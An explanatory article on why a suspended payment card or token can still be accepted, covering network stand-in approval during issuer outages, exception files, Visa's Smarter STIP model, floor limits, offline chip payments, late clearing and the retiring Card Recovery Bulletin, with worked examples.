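# When a revoked payment card or token is still accepted: stand-in approval, floor limits, offline payments and late clearing

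## How a card payment is approved and what revoking a credential changes

A payment credential is whatever a buyer presents to pay from a card account: the card number, the chip on the card, or a substitute number stored in a phone or at a shop. Revocation is any act meant to stop that credential from working, such as a bank blocking a stolen card or a customer freezing a card from an app. Suspension is a revocation that the bank or the customer can later undo.

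A bank can record a revocation within seconds, but the revoked credential can still work for some purchases for some time. A card purchase passes through several companies, and on some routes whoever approves it doesn't check the bank's record, or checks a copy that predates the revocation. Most of these routes exist for reasons that have little to do with revocation, such as allowing sales to continue when a bank's computers fail or when an aircraft crew is selling drinks without a connection.

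### From order to settlement

An ordinary card purchase involves a cardholder, a merchant, an issuer, an acquirer and a card network. The issuer, the bank or firm that provides the card or account, normally decides whether to approve a purchase. The acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and sets the rules both must follow.

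Suppose a cardholder orders an $80 kettle from an online shop. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, which sends a request over the network to the issuer. The issuer checks whether the account is open and has enough money or credit, looks for signs of fraud, and sends back an approval or a decline. This decision is called the authorization. Visa (2024) requires issuers to evaluate each purchase individually. An issuer may not refuse whole categories of purchases, such as those from a particular country or of a particular transaction type, unless it faces an immediate fraud threat or a law or another Visa rule makes an exception. If the issuer takes too long to answer, the request usually goes to stand-in processing, in which the network approves or declines on the issuer's behalf.

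Say the issuer approves. It puts a hold of $80 on the account, and at 11:51 no money has moved.

Clearing begins after the shop ships the kettle on Wednesday, when its acquirer sends a second message requesting payment for the charge. The issuer matches that message to Monday's approval, lifts the hold and posts the charge to the account. Settlement is the transfer of money from the issuer to the acquirer. Visa requires the issuer to pay the acquirer for a purchase made with a valid card, and the acquirer to pay the merchant promptly once the merchant has submitted the charge.

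The gap between the two messages can be long. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) distinguish a final authorization, for a known amount that the merchant expects to collect, from a preauthorization, for an estimate or an order that might not be completed. Under a final authorization, the acquirer has seven calendar days from the approval to present the charge, which must equal the approved amount. Under a preauthorization it has thirty days, which suits hotels and car rental firms because they learn the actual bill only at checkout or when the car is returned.

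Not every card purchase has this gap. Mastercard also runs a single-message system, in which one message can both request approval and post the charge. However, Mastercard requires separate authorization and clearing messages in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Gibraltar, and an online order like the one for the kettle normally uses separate messages elsewhere too.

### Card numbers, tokens and cryptograms

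The card number identifies an account at an issuer, but it is hard to keep secret because every shop that takes it could copy it. A payment token is a substitute for the card number. EMVCo (2024), the body through which the card networks maintain their shared technical standards, describes tokens as usable wherever merchants traditionally took the card number. Tokens are safer because their use can be restricted. *Tokenisation* (2016), from the Berlin Group, a European payment standards initiative, explains that a token can be limited to one device, merchant, type of transaction, date range or sales channel.

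A token service provider generates and issues the tokens, according to *Token Service Provider (TSP)*, a page from PCI SSC, the council that sets security standards for card data. The provider is often the card network. When a shop submits a token, the token service checks it, swaps it for the real card number and passes the request to the issuer. A card can have many tokens at once, such as one in a phone, one at a grocer and perhaps one that an AI agent uses to shop. EMVCo also describes a reference that links purchases made with tokens to the underlying card number, so that services such as fraud screening can still cover the whole account.

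Tokens are becoming the normal credential for stored cards, at least in Europe. Mastercard will require them for stored-card purchases in the region from 1 October 2026, with some countries excluded, according to J.P. Morgan's summary of the timetable.

Chips and many tokens come with a further protection, the cryptogram, a one-time code that proves the chip or token is genuine. The Smart Card Alliance's *Card Payments Roadmap in the United States* (2013), a trade group's white paper, sets out how a chip makes one. The issuer holds a master key. From that key and the card number it derives a key for the individual card, and it loads this card key into a protected area of the chip. At each purchase the chip runs an algorithm over details of the card, the terminal and the transaction. In outline:

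- card key = *f*(master key, card number)
- cryptogram = *g*(card key, card data, terminal data, transaction data)

The issuer derives the card's key again from the card number and uses it to check the cryptogram, so it doesn't need to store millions of keys. Some of the cryptogram's inputs change every time, including a counter that the chip advances with each transaction, so a cryptogram copied from one purchase can't be used for another. *EMV*, a glossary of chip-card terms from the payment processor First Data, adds that a count that repeats, falls or jumps by a large amount may indicate copied data.

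So a valid cryptogram is good evidence that a real chip holding the right key took part in this purchase, but it doesn't show that the issuer still allows the chip to be used. Neither function above takes the account's status as an input, and suspending the account in the issuer's system doesn't change the key inside the chip. The chip can still compute a valid cryptogram ten minutes after the suspension. The issuer declines the purchase because it looks up the account in a separate step. Anyone who checks only the cryptogram won't detect the suspension.

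The checks that a shop's terminal can make without a connection also can't show whether a card has been stolen since it was produced. The terminal uses a stored public key from the card network to verify the issuer's certificate, then uses the issuer's key to verify data on the card. In the simplest version, as the Smart Card Alliance describes it, the card presents a signature that the issuer made when it produced the card. More advanced cards compute a new signature for every purchase, but the certificate used to verify it still dates from production.

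Card networks have a separate message for checking an account's status. Under Mastercard's rules, a merchant or acquirer can ask the issuer whether an account is "open and active" by sending an account status inquiry, which is a request for a zero amount. The issuer must answer accurately. Mastercard counts it as a breach if an issuer declines the inquiry and then, within 24 hours, approves a purchase on the same account at the same merchant. Even an accurate answer covers only the account's status at the time of the inquiry.

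### Where a revocation can be recorded

There is no single register of revoked credentials. At least five kinds of record can hold the fact, and different parties consult them.

| Record | Who keeps it | Who consults it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's account system | The issuer | The issuer, for requests that reach it |
| Exception file | The card network | The network, chiefly when it decides for the issuer |
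| Token record | The token service | The token service, when a merchant submits the token |
| The chip | The issuer, by commands sent through a terminal | The chip, during a purchase |
| List of cancelled cards | The merchant or terminal, from a supplied file | The merchant or terminal, when it skips authorization |

The exception file is a list of accounts that need special treatment, such as cards that their owners have reported lost or stolen. An issuer can block a card in its own system before the network's file shows the change, and it is hard for outsiders to establish how long the two can differ. Visa omits certain details about its network's security from the public edition of its rules.

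If the cardholder suspends only the token at the grocer, the card number and the other tokens still work, which is usually the reason for having separate tokens. The suspension therefore doesn't stop someone who has copied the card number. Blocking the whole account will stop a token purchase if the request reaches the issuer, whatever the token record shows. Visa assigns responsibility for what happens on a token to the licensee of the number range behind the real card number, ordinarily the issuer or its sponsoring bank, so using a token doesn't by itself move that responsibility to the shop.

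A cardholder can't assume that removing a card from a phone revokes it everywhere. Marqeta's *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a notice from a company that runs card-issuing software, lists a Mastercard change due on 16 October 2026 to simplify authorization for purchases "submitted with tokens that a consumer has deleted from their device wallet". Such purchases evidently still occur, including ones that merchants start themselves. It is unclear from Marqeta's one-line summary whether the change will lead to more declines or more approvals.

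An issuer can block a card through its chip, but only while the card is in a terminal with a live connection. First Data lists blocking the account and blocking the entire card among the things an issuer can do by script, a secure command that changes the data on a chip already in the customer's hands. Until a stolen card is used in a connected terminal, the issuer can't change its chip.

Lists of cancelled cards are the oldest of these records. Visa distributes one, the Card Recovery Bulletin, so that merchants can check account numbers on purchases they accept without authorization. Under Visa's *Card Recovery Bulletin, Condition 11.1*, a merchant who took a listed card, and neither obtained an authorization that day nor checked the bulletin when required, must accept the dispute (or chargeback, in which the issuer sends the charge back to the acquirer) and bear the loss. The *Dispute Rules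 Content Pack for Visa release notes* from ServiceNow, a business software company, label the same condition "Card recovery bulletin or exception file". According to Marqeta, Visa will retire the bulletin on 23 October 2026, stop distributing its files and withdraw that ground for a dispute.

### Who decides, and on what record

Whether a revoked credential still works comes down to four questions about the route a purchase takes:

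1. Who decides to accept it?
2. Which record, if any, do they consult?
3. How old is that record?
4. Who bears the loss if the decision turns out wrong?

For an ordinary online purchase, the issuer decides whether to approve the payment by checking its own account system, which is current to within seconds. If the card is suspended, the issuer declines the payment, so there is no loss to dispute.

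Banks advertise how quickly a customer can freeze a card, but this is only how quickly the issuer's own record changes. Anyone who approves payments using a copy of that record won't see the freeze until the copy is next updated. Suppose a terminal receives a new list of cancelled cards every Sunday at noon. A card frozen at noon on Monday won't appear on the terminal's list for six days, even if the issuer recorded the freeze instantly. If whoever approves the payment doesn't check the card's status at all, only another control, such as a spending limit or an expiry date, can stop the purchase.

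The answer to the fourth question determines who has a reason to address the other three. A merchant that always gets paid has little reason to spend money on a better connection. The answer does not always follow from who made the decision. For example, Mastercard's rules require an issuer to accept a chip purchase that arrives for clearing after an offline authorization, in which the card and terminal approve the payment without contacting the issuer at the time.

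### Suspended at noon on Monday

At noon, ten minutes after ordering the kettle, the cardholder sees a charge on her account that she doesn't recognize. She suspends the credential, which may be her plastic card or a token held by a shop or an AI agent. The issuer's system shows the suspension at 12:00, but the other records don't change until someone updates them.

At 12:10 someone uses the credential, which was suspended at noon, to buy $60 headphones. If the purchase goes through, whoever accepted it made a new decision after the suspension, using a status record from before noon or no status record. Checking a current record would have prevented this.

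The issuer correctly approved the kettle purchase at 11:50, when the credential was good. The charge arrived for clearing on Wednesday, two days after the suspension, and the issuer paid it. The clearing message was a claim for payment under the existing approval, so no one consulted a stale record or made a new decision about the credential. Even a perfect, instantly shared list of revoked cards would not have stopped this payment.

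People confuse charges approved before a card was suspended with charges approved afterward because both can appear on a bank statement with a posting date after the suspension. The authorization time distinguishes them.

To cancel the kettle purchase, the cardholder has to go to the shop, because the merchant's side sends the reversal, the message that cancels an approval. Mastercard requires the merchant to send it within 24 hours of cancelling a sale, and the issuer must lift the hold within 60 minutes of matching the reversal to the approval. If the shop suspects in good faith that an online order is fraudulent, it has 72 hours from the authorization request to turn the approval into a decline. Otherwise, the charge will normally go through. While the approval lasts, which is seven or thirty days, Mastercard protects the acquirer from a chargeback for missing authorization. After that,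 Mastercard treats the approved amount as zero.

This protection doesn't cover fraud. If a thief placed the kettle order at 11:50, the issuer keeps whatever right it has to dispute the charge as fraudulent, and the suspension at noon doesn't add to that right. If the cardholder placed the order herself, she presumably still wants the kettle, and she would lose it if suspending the card cancelled every outstanding approval.

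The headphone purchase is harder to predict. If the issuer is online at 12:10, it declines the payment. If the issuer's computers went down at 12:05, the network may decide instead, and the suspension affects that decision only if it has already reached a record the network checks.

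## Approval by the network when the issuer cannot be reached

The issuer's computers go down at 12:05, but the shop selling the headphones has no way of knowing. At 12:10 it sends its request to the acquirer, which passes it to the network. The issuer doesn't answer, so the network decides in its place and the shop still gets a reply.

Networks approve purchases when the issuer cannot be reached because otherwise a bank's customers would be turned away whenever its systems failed. Visa's *Smarter STIP*, a paper about the network's stand-in service, describes an eight-hour outage at a large Canadian card processor on 15 February 2019. Stand-in processing declined all 600,000 purchases that arrived in that time. Most of those customers presumably had valid cards and enough money. To approve their purchases, the network has to decide without the issuer's record, so it can also approve a purchase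 on a credential that the issuer has suspended.

### From the time-out to the advice

In outline, a purchase goes through stand-in processing like this:

1. The network forwards the request to the issuer and starts a timer.
2. If the timer runs out, the network passes the request to its stand-in system.
3. The stand-in system checks that the credential is genuine, for example by verifying the chip's cryptogram.
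4. It looks for the account in the exception file.
5. It compares the purchase with limits that the issuer set in advance.
6. It approves or declines, and the network sends the answer to the acquirer.
7. Once the issuer is back, the network sends it an advice, which is a message reporting what the network decided.

The order of steps 3 to 5 may differ between networks.

The time-out in step 2 can occur when the issuer's computers have broken down, or when they are working but overloaded. Under Mastercard's processing rules, any request that the issuer fails to answer in time goes to stand-in processing, or to another provider that the issuer has named. The network may therefore decide without the suspension even when the database that holds it is working.

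Of these checks, only the exception file in step 4 is meant to catch a revocation, and it works only if someone has added the account to it. Mastercard's *Customer Interface Specification* (2013), an old manual for messages between banks and the network, lists two messages for updating files, a request from the issuer and a confirmation from the network. The network's copy can be nearly as current as the issuer's if the issuer sends an update as soon as a customer freezes a card, but it can be most of a day old if the issuer sends each day's changes overnight.

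An outage makes this worse, because an issuer that can't answer purchase requests may not be able to send file updates either. The hardest case is a card reported stolen during an outage, because the bank's call center may still be taking reports but may have no way to send them to the network until the connection is back.

The advice in step 7 comes too late to change the answer the shop received, but it is still useful. The 2013 manual describes delivery of these messages as guaranteed, with the network storing them and the issuer acknowledging them. When the issuer recovers, it can compare the advices with its own list of suspended accounts and find the headphones purchase straight away, perhaps days before the charge arrives for clearing. If the shop hasn't shipped the headphones, the issuer can try to warn it in time to cancel the sale. The warning is much less useful if the thief has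 already walked out of a store with them.

### Limits that the issuer can raise but not lower

Mastercard mostly doesn't let issuers avoid these risks by declining everything during an outage. Its general rulebook (Mastercard, 2026) requires each issuer to keep a working connection to the network 24 hours a day and to provide authorization at its own expense. Its processing rules of June 2025 also require issuers to use stand-in processing for all of their Mastercard cards.

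The issuer sets limits on what the network may approve while the issuer's systems are down, both for single purchases and for running totals over several days. It can set these limits higher than Mastercard's defaults, but not lower.

The main exception is for debit cards in the United States, where issuers may go below the defaults. Mastercard still sets minimums for most of these limits:

| U.S. debit card | Lowest limit for one in-person purchase | Lowest total for day 1 | Lowest total for day 4 |
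|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| Enhanced | $100 | $100 | $400 |
| Business or professional | $400 | $750 | $1,000 |

The in-person figures apply only to certain categories of purchase. The totals appear to be cumulative, so a standard card's $200 would cover all four days together. Issuers may also limit the number of purchases, but they must allow at least four on the first day and six by the fourth day.

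Mastercard lets U.S. debit issuers set the single-purchase limit below the default for purchases made without the card present, which include nearly everything bought online, and it gives no minimum. An issuer could apparently set the limit low enough to block most online purchases during an outage, but this would also block purchases by honest customers.

Two other measures can decline requests in stand-in processing, but neither targets one customer's frozen card. A blocking service declines every such request, but it is meant for ranges of card numbers that aren't in use and for situations where regulation rules out stand-in processing. Mastercard also reserves the right to decline some or all stand-in requests for a range of card numbers if it detects fraud on that range.

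In the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Gibraltar, issuers can choose which company carries their authorization messages, and Mastercard's own stand-in service is optional unless that company requires it. The chosen company must still run a backup that can approve purchases for the issuer, and the issuer must again set its limits at or above Mastercard's defaults. In its Europe region, Mastercard also counts an issuer as substandard if it leaves more than 1% of requests unanswered in two months out of any six, and then orders it to adopt the stand-in service.

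Mastercard requires issuers to have the network verify several codes during stand-in processing: chip cryptograms, the security code on magnetic stripes and, for cards enrolled in Mastercard's online identity check, the code showing that the check took place. Checking the PIN is optional. These measures make it hard to use a counterfeit card during an outage, but they don't stop the use of a genuine card that its owner has suspended, because its chip still produces valid cryptograms.

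If the network approves a purchase it shouldn't have, the issuer pays. Mastercard makes the issuer liable for every purchase that its stand-in service authorizes, whether or not anyone checked a PIN. The stand-in rule doesn't mention disputes, so the issuer may still have the right to dispute the charge as fraud, as it would if it had approved the purchase itself.

An issuer is also unlikely to recover the money from the network. Mastercard provides its systems "as-is" by default, and issuers take on the risk of using them. If a court refuses to uphold those terms, Mastercard limits its total liability to $250,000 or what the issuer paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is less. So an issuer might bear the loss even if it had put a stolen card on the exception file and could show that the network approved a purchase on it anyway.

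The issuer bears the loss and can't opt out, so it has good reason to prevent outages and to get its revocations into the network's files quickly in case one happens. Mastercard also fines issuers that miss its performance standards, starting at $15,000, which is a small sum for a large bank.

### The headphones with and without a network record

In the example of the $60 headphones, we assume that the issuer comes back online at 13:00 and that the price is within its stand-in limits.

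**The suspension is recorded only at the issuer.** The cardholder suspends her card at 12:00, and the issuer updates its own account system but goes down at 12:05 without having told the network. At 12:10 the request arrives, the timer runs out, and the stand-in system takes over. The network approves the purchase because the card details are genuine, the account isn't on the exception file, and the amount is within the limit. At 13:00 the issuer receives an advice of a $60 approval made on its behalf, on an account it suspended an hour earlier.

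Nothing malfunctioned at the network, which applied the issuer's instructions to the records it had.

**The issuer also records the suspension at the network.** This time the issuer sends a file update at 12:01, and the network confirms it. The outage begins at 12:05 as before, but at 12:10 the stand-in system finds the account on the exception file and declines the purchase, as the issuer would have done.

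The limits can also block a purchase on a suspended card by coincidence. If the card is a standard U.S. debit card with the lowest limits in the table, the network declines the $60 headphones even without a record of the suspension, because the total for the first day is $50. It would decline an honest customer's $60 purchase for the same reason. On an enhanced card with the lowest totals, the headphones are within the $100 limit, but a second pair would exceed it.

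Suppose instead that the cardholder suspended only the token stored at a shop. If an exception file entry covers the whole account, it is the wrong place to record this, because it would also block her plastic card and her other tokens. The suspension belongs in the token service's record, which the service checks before the request goes on to the issuer, so an outage at the issuer needn't affect the check.

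The 2013 Mastercard manual offers some evidence, though old, that Mastercard's system works this way. It includes a code for rejecting a token that doesn't correctly match a card number, and another for advising the issuer of the token service's actions. These codes show that the network could reject a purchase at the token stage, but they don't prove that it would have stopped the headphones purchase, because a suspended token isn't the same as a mismatched one. If the network also rejects suspended tokens, suspending a token could be more reliable during an outage than freezing the card, provided the bank's app changes the token record and doesn't just set a flag in the bank's own system.

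Copying every freeze to the network can also lead it to decline valid cards. Cardholders often freeze a mislaid card, then find it and unfreeze it. If the issuer goes down before it can remove the card from the exception file, the network will still decline it. This could be one reason for an issuer to send theft reports immediately but treat temporary freezes differently, although practice probably varies.

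### Visa's learned model

The issuer's preset limits are crude. In the older system Visa describes, stand-in processing applied the same fixed rules to every account in a range of card numbers, whatever its history. Issuers also tended to set the limits cautiously. Visa put the approval rate at 67% in what it called influential stand-in incidents, against an average of 93% when issuers decided for themselves. On 17 January 2019, one of the largest banks in Latin America was unreachable for three hours, and stand-in processing approved only 49% of purchases and declined 200,000.

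Visa counted 101 million outage transactions a year. If the gap between 67% and 93% held for all of them, stand-in processing was declining about 26 million purchases a year that issuers would have approved.

In October 2020 Visa launched Smarter STIP, a machine-learning model that predicts what the issuer would have decided. It is a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes a series of events in order. Visa trained it on billions of transactions from a six-month period, with separate versions for six regions. Most of the data came from ordinary purchases that issuers had decided themselves, because stand-in cases were too few and didn't show what the issuer would have done. Visa grouped the purchases by account so the model could use an account's long history to predict the next decision.

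According to Visa, the model agreed with issuers more than 95% of the time, and its approval rate stayed within 1% of theirs on average over a six-month test. During a real outage at a European bank, approvals rose by more than 30% for purchases without the card present and by 20% for in-person purchases. Hundreds of clients had signed up by the time Visa wrote the paper. These figures come from the period around the launch, and Visa may have changed the model substantially since.

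If issuers approve 93% of purchases, a system that approved every purchase would match their decisions 93% of the time, only two points below the model's 95%. Out of 100 purchases, the model could get five wrong, and in the worst case all five would be among the seven or so that the issuer would have declined. Visa also tracked the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and found it stable over the six months. But even a good F1 score covers declines of every kind, and revoked cards are probably a small part of them. Visa notes that most declines come from things like activity limits and low balances.

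A revocation is harder to predict than a low balance. Heavy spending shows up in the account's history, and the model can learn that issuers tend to decline the next purchase after it, but freezing a card in an app is not preceded by any such pattern of purchases. In the running example, the most recent event on the account is the issuer approving an $80 kettle at 11:50. If the model predicts what the issuer usually does with an account like this, it will probably approve the headphones.

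Visa needed more than a week to train the model, so a suspension made ten minutes ago can't have influenced the training. The model might still detect the suspension from the account's latest transactions if the issuer had declined one after suspending the card. In this case the issuer went down five minutes after the suspension and nobody tried to use the card in that time, so there was no decline to detect.

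The network needs to check the exception file and the token record before running the model, and decline the purchase if either shows a block. The order matters less than whether a block always overrides an approval. This lookup would take little computation and let the model handle the purchases it was designed for. Visa may well do this already, but its paper doesn't mention the exception file or token status, so readers can't tell from it whether the lookup comes before the model's prediction, after it or not at all.

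### When stand-in processing fails too

Stand-in processing can also be unavailable. Mastercard has a fallback, X-Code processing, for purchases that neither the issuer nor the stand-in system can decide. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates*, a card processor's guide to rule changes for its clients, describes it as a way for the Mastercard network to keep making decisions in an outage, so any approval again comes from the network.

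The guide does not specify the largest amount that X-Code processing can approve or who bears the loss. The issuer seems most likely to bear it, because Mastercard generally requires issuers to accept and pay for purchases made with cards they issued. The liability rule for stand-in approvals is less helpful because it mentions only the Stand-In Processing Service.

It is also unclear which records are available to X-Code processing. If the exception file is part of the same system as stand-in processing, the failure that triggers X-Code could also make the file unavailable. Then even an issuer that had sent its revocations promptly would be protected only by whatever amount limit applies. If the network keeps a separate copy, the decision could be nearly as safe as ordinary stand-in processing.

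According to SoFi Tech Solutions, X-Code processing has also covered purchases made with tokens from Mastercard's token service, the Mastercard Digital Enablement Service, since 2 June 2026. This is a processor's summary of a Mastercard announcement, so the details could differ from Mastercard's text. The network can now approve a token purchase that neither the issuer nor the stand-in system could decide. Before the change, such a purchase would presumably have failed.

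That removes a small, accidental protection for anyone relying on revocation. How much this matters depends on the token service. If the service is still running and refuses suspended tokens before X-Code processing begins, suspending a token works as well as it did before. The risk is greater when the cardholder has frozen the whole card at the issuer but the token record still shows the token as active. The network then has a valid token, cannot reach the issuer and may have no exception file.

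### What an outage could cost

For a single attempt to use a revoked credential, the expected loss is roughly:

expected loss = chance the issuer is unreachable × chance the network approves × purchase amount

If the revocation hasn't reached the network, the expected loss on the $60 headphones is 0.01 × 0.67 × $60, or about 40 cents. This uses a 1% chance that the issuer is unreachable, which is the failure rate above which Mastercard considers a European issuer substandard, and Visa's older approval rate of 67%. Many issuers are presumably more reliable, which would make the expected loss smaller.

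Mastercard allows up to ten hours of scheduled maintenance and four hours of emergency maintenance a month for processing cash machine transactions in the United States, which gives another estimate of downtime. An issuer that used all fourteen hours would be unavailable about 1.9% of the time, and the expected loss would be about 77 cents. Cash machine rules are only a rough guide to purchases, but the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude.

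These averages are low because the issuer is nearly always available, so they don't show how much could be lost during an outage. Suppose someone attempts a $60 purchase every half hour during a three-hour outage, like the one in Latin America. The six attempts come to $360, of which the network would approve about $241 at a 67% approval rate and $335 at 93%. A $100 daily limit would reduce the loss to $60, since a second purchase would exceed it. With a $750 limit, all six could go through.

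The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a whole network. It assumes that one in 10,000 of Visa's 101 million yearly outage transactions involves a revoked credential, that the average purchase is $60 and that none of the revocations has reached the network. Of these numbers, only the 101 million comes from Visa. The network would approve about $406,000 of these purchases a year at the 67% rate and $564,000 at the 93% rate. If the share were one in 1,000, both amounts would be ten times larger.

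Raising the approval rate from 67% to 93% therefore adds about $158,000 in purchases on revoked credentials and, on the same assumptions, nearly $1.6 billion in purchases on all others. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the higher rate, because a merchant that loses a sale loses only its profit, while an issuer that pays for a fraudulent purchase can lose the full price. Still, the gap is so wide that a network has little reason to decline more purchases overall. It would do better to get revocations into its files sooner. If issuers did this for nine in ten of the revoked credentials, the $564,000 would fall to about $56,000 without lowering the approval rate for good cards.

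## Floor limits and purchases that skip authorization

Below a floor limit, the shop may accept a card without sending an authorization request, so the network has no chance to look the card up as it would in stand-in processing. The shop hands over the goods and submits the charge for clearing later, and until then neither the issuer nor the network knows about the purchase.

Visa (2020) defines a floor limit as "the transaction amount above which a merchant is required to obtain online authorization". If the limit is $50, a shop must get authorization for $60 headphones but not for a $30 umbrella, though it can still request it. The limit applies to the whole purchase. Visa forbids merchants from splitting a purchase across several receipts, with exceptions such as installments and individual airline tickets, so the shop can't ring up the headphones as two sales of $30.

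If the floor limit is zero, every purchase needs authorization. Many markets now work this way.

### Amounts that people confuse with the floor limit

Three other amounts also affect what happens at a checkout, and none of them decides whether the network requires authorization.

| Amount | Who sets it | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Floor limit | The card network | The merchant must request online authorization |
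| Contactless PIN limit | The card network, by country | The buyer must enter a PIN or prove their identity in another way |
| Chip's offline limit | The issuer, on the chip | The chip must go online before it approves more purchases offline |
| Merchant's offline cap | The merchant | The merchant refuses the sale while it has no connection |

The chip's offline limit applies to a running total, so several small purchases can use it up, whereas the floor limit applies to each purchase separately. The merchant sets its own cap based on how much it is willing to risk during an outage. A shop with a $200 cap in a country with a zero floor limit still needs authorization for every sale it accepts during an outage, but it gets that authorization after the sale.

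The floor limit and the PIN limit are the easiest to confuse because they have sometimes been the same amount. In the Philippines, both were PHP 2,000 for Visa cards until 2020. Under the timetable Visa published that January, the limit for purchases without a PIN or signature rose to PHP 5,000 on 17 July, and the floor limit fell to zero on 17 October. For a PHP 1,500 grocery bill on a local card, a shop needed neither a PIN nor authorization in September. In November it still didn't need a PIN, but it had to request authorization, so the issuer could refuse a suspended card. Foreign cards already needed authorization because the old floor limit covered only domestic purchases.

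The trade press also sometimes confuses floor limits with signature thresholds. Digital Transactions, a payments news site, used "floor limit" for the $50 threshold below which some U.S. shops could skip the signature. It also reported that about 80% of Visa's in-person purchases in the United States were under $50. If $50 had been a real floor limit at every shop, shops could have accepted all of those purchases without checking the card's status.

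### From telephone calls to zero

Floor limits date from when shops got authorization by telephone. A clerk called an authorization center, read out the card number and the amount, and waited with the customer for an answer. The call wasn't worth making for a small purchase such as a pair of socks.

A rough rule for where to set the limit is:

break-even amount = cost of asking ÷ chance that asking prevents a loss

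Suppose a call costs $1 in staff time and phone charges, and one purchase in 100 is on a bad card. The break-even amount is then $100, because 100 calls cost as much as the one loss they prevent. The numbers are made up, and the rule assumes that the whole purchase price would be lost.

Shops could also check a printed list of cancelled cards, which was quicker than calling. If the list catches half the bad cards, a call then prevents a loss in only one purchase out of 200, and the break-even amount doubles to $200. The list therefore justified a higher floor limit, which helps explain why the two were used together.

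A shop that set its own floor limit would probably have called for authorization too rarely, because it paid for the call, while the issuer usually bore the loss if the card was bad and wasn't on the list. That gave the network a reason to set the limit itself.

Electronic terminals made authorization cheaper. If a terminal can send the request automatically for one cent, the break-even amount in the first example falls from $100 to $1, which leaves little reason to keep a floor limit. Visa says zero limits can lead to fewer disputes and "better cardholder management". It doesn't explain the second benefit, but an issuer that learns of every purchase as it happens can at least keep the customer's available balance up to date.

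### How the United States closed the path

Visa (2017) set out a minimum configuration for chip terminals in the United States that sends every purchase online. During a purchase, a chip terminal records what has happened as a series of flags, and it uses these to decide what to do:

1. The terminal compares the amount with the floor limit. If the amount equals or exceeds the limit, it sets a flag.
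2. It compares its flags with a list of reasons to decline. If any flag matches, it declines.
3. It compares them with a list of reasons to go online. If any flag matches, it asks for online authorization. The chip can go along with this or decline, but it can't approve the purchase offline.
4. If the terminal can't get a connection, it uses a third list. If any flag matches, it declines.

Each list has two versions, one in the terminal's settings and one the issuer put on the card, and a match with either is enough.

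With a floor limit of zero, every purchase sets the flag in step 1. Visa's settings put that flag on the lists in steps 3 and 4, so the terminal goes online for every purchase it hasn't already declined, and declines the purchase if the connection is down. Visa warns that labeling a terminal as online-only doesn't guarantee this unless the limit and the list are also set. A terminal model that can work offline can also be used as online-only if the merchant's supplier gives it these settings.

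Contactless readers have a separate floor limit, which Visa also sets to zero. They have two other limits, set largely independently. The cap on contactless purchases is at the maximum or left empty, so a customer can tap for any amount. The limit for purchases without a signature or PIN is $25 or $50 at merchants in Visa's program for small purchases, and zero elsewhere. At a merchant in that program, a customer can therefore tap for a $10 sandwich without a signature or PIN, but the issuer still receives the request and can decline it.

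Visa's reasons for this design were that the United States already had a reliable online network for magnetic-stripe cards, and that chip terminals that only work online are cheaper to build and test. These terminals also don't need to store the public keys used to check cards offline. Stopping suspended cards was a useful side effect that Visa didn't list among its reasons.

When a shop loses its connection, this design makes the terminal decline good cards along with bad ones. The shop can still hand over the goods and request authorization later, but it bears the loss if the issuer declines.

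Quick Chip, Visa's faster version of this configuration, lets the customer remove the card before the issuer's response arrives. The terminal therefore can't deliver the commands, called scripts, that an issuer uses to change a chip, so the issuer can't use it to block the chip of a stolen card. This makes little difference in the United States, where the issuer can decline each purchase. It could matter if someone took the card to a country whose terminals accept purchases offline, but Visa notes that U.S. chip cards typically don't support offline approval.

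### Where floor limits remain

There is no complete public list of the remaining floor limits. Visa's rules of April 2024 require a merchant to request authorization for the final amount when it is known and is above "the applicable Floor Limit". For the figures, the rules refer to "Section X", which the public edition leaves out. Visa refers merchants to their acquirer agreements for additional requirements, so a shop can presumably find its own limit there, but an outsider can't look up the limit for a given country or type of shop.

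Notices from Visa and from acquirers give part of the picture:

| Market | Network | Change to the floor limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Visa | Zero for chip and contactless | In place by August 2017 |
| United Kingdom | Visa and Mastercard | Zero for contactless | In place by September 2019 |
| Ireland | Visa | Zero for contactless | In place by September 2019 |
| Merchants served by Nets | Visa | Zero | 18 October 2019 |
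| Philippines | Visa | From PHP 2,000 to zero | 17 October 2020 |

The British and Irish entries come from Worldpay's *Final reminder* (2019), an acquirer's notice to its merchants. It covers only contactless purchases, so it doesn't show what happened when a customer inserted the card. It is also limited evidence about Mastercard, because it gives a Mastercard change for only one country.

According to Nets' *Visa Zero floor limit* (2023), a notice from a Nordic acquirer, Visa required "all merchants" accepting its cards to have a zero floor limit. This requirement can't have applied worldwide from October 2019, because the Philippines still had its PHP 2,000 limit a year later. Nets also says that special agreements with merchants continue, but doesn't name the merchants or the amounts. Non-zero limits are probably now exceptions for particular countries or merchants.

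An online shop probably doesn't need a floor limit, since it already has a connection and can usually wait for an answer before it ships. In its rules, Visa instructs online merchants to try to obtain the card's expiration date and include it in the authorization request for purchases that the cardholder hasn't authenticated. This implies that merchants request authorization for those purchases, but the public text of the rules doesn't state that the floor limit for online purchases is zero everywhere.

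The rules allow something similar for very small online purchases, which a merchant can combine into one charge that Visa calls an aggregated transaction. For online purchases in the United States, the merchant must obtain an authorization of no more than $15 at the start of each session. If a customer starts a session at 11:50 and suspends her card at noon, a $3 song she buys at 12:10 could apparently fall under the earlier approval without a new request, so the purchase would skip a check of the card's current status.

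### The Card Recovery Bulletin and its retirement

The Card Recovery Bulletin was Visa's main safeguard for purchases below the floor limit. Merchants had a reason to check it because condition 11.1 could leave them with the loss if they accepted a listed card. According to Quavo's summary, *Card Recovery Bulletin or Exception File 11.1*, the condition applies only if the card was in the bulletin for the merchant's Visa region on the day of the purchase. A listing in one region therefore doesn't help the issuer if a thief uses the card in another. The issuer has 75 calendar days from the processing date to start the dispute.

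Under Visa's guidance for merchants, a merchant can defend itself by showing that it has already refunded the purchase, that the cardholder has dropped the dispute, or that the purchase took place at a chip terminal or a contactless-only device. The last defense covers most modern checkouts and matches a rule that exempted merchants from checking the bulletin at chip-reading devices. By the 2020s, the bulletin probably mattered mainly to shops that still swiped magnetic stripes or wrote down card numbers.

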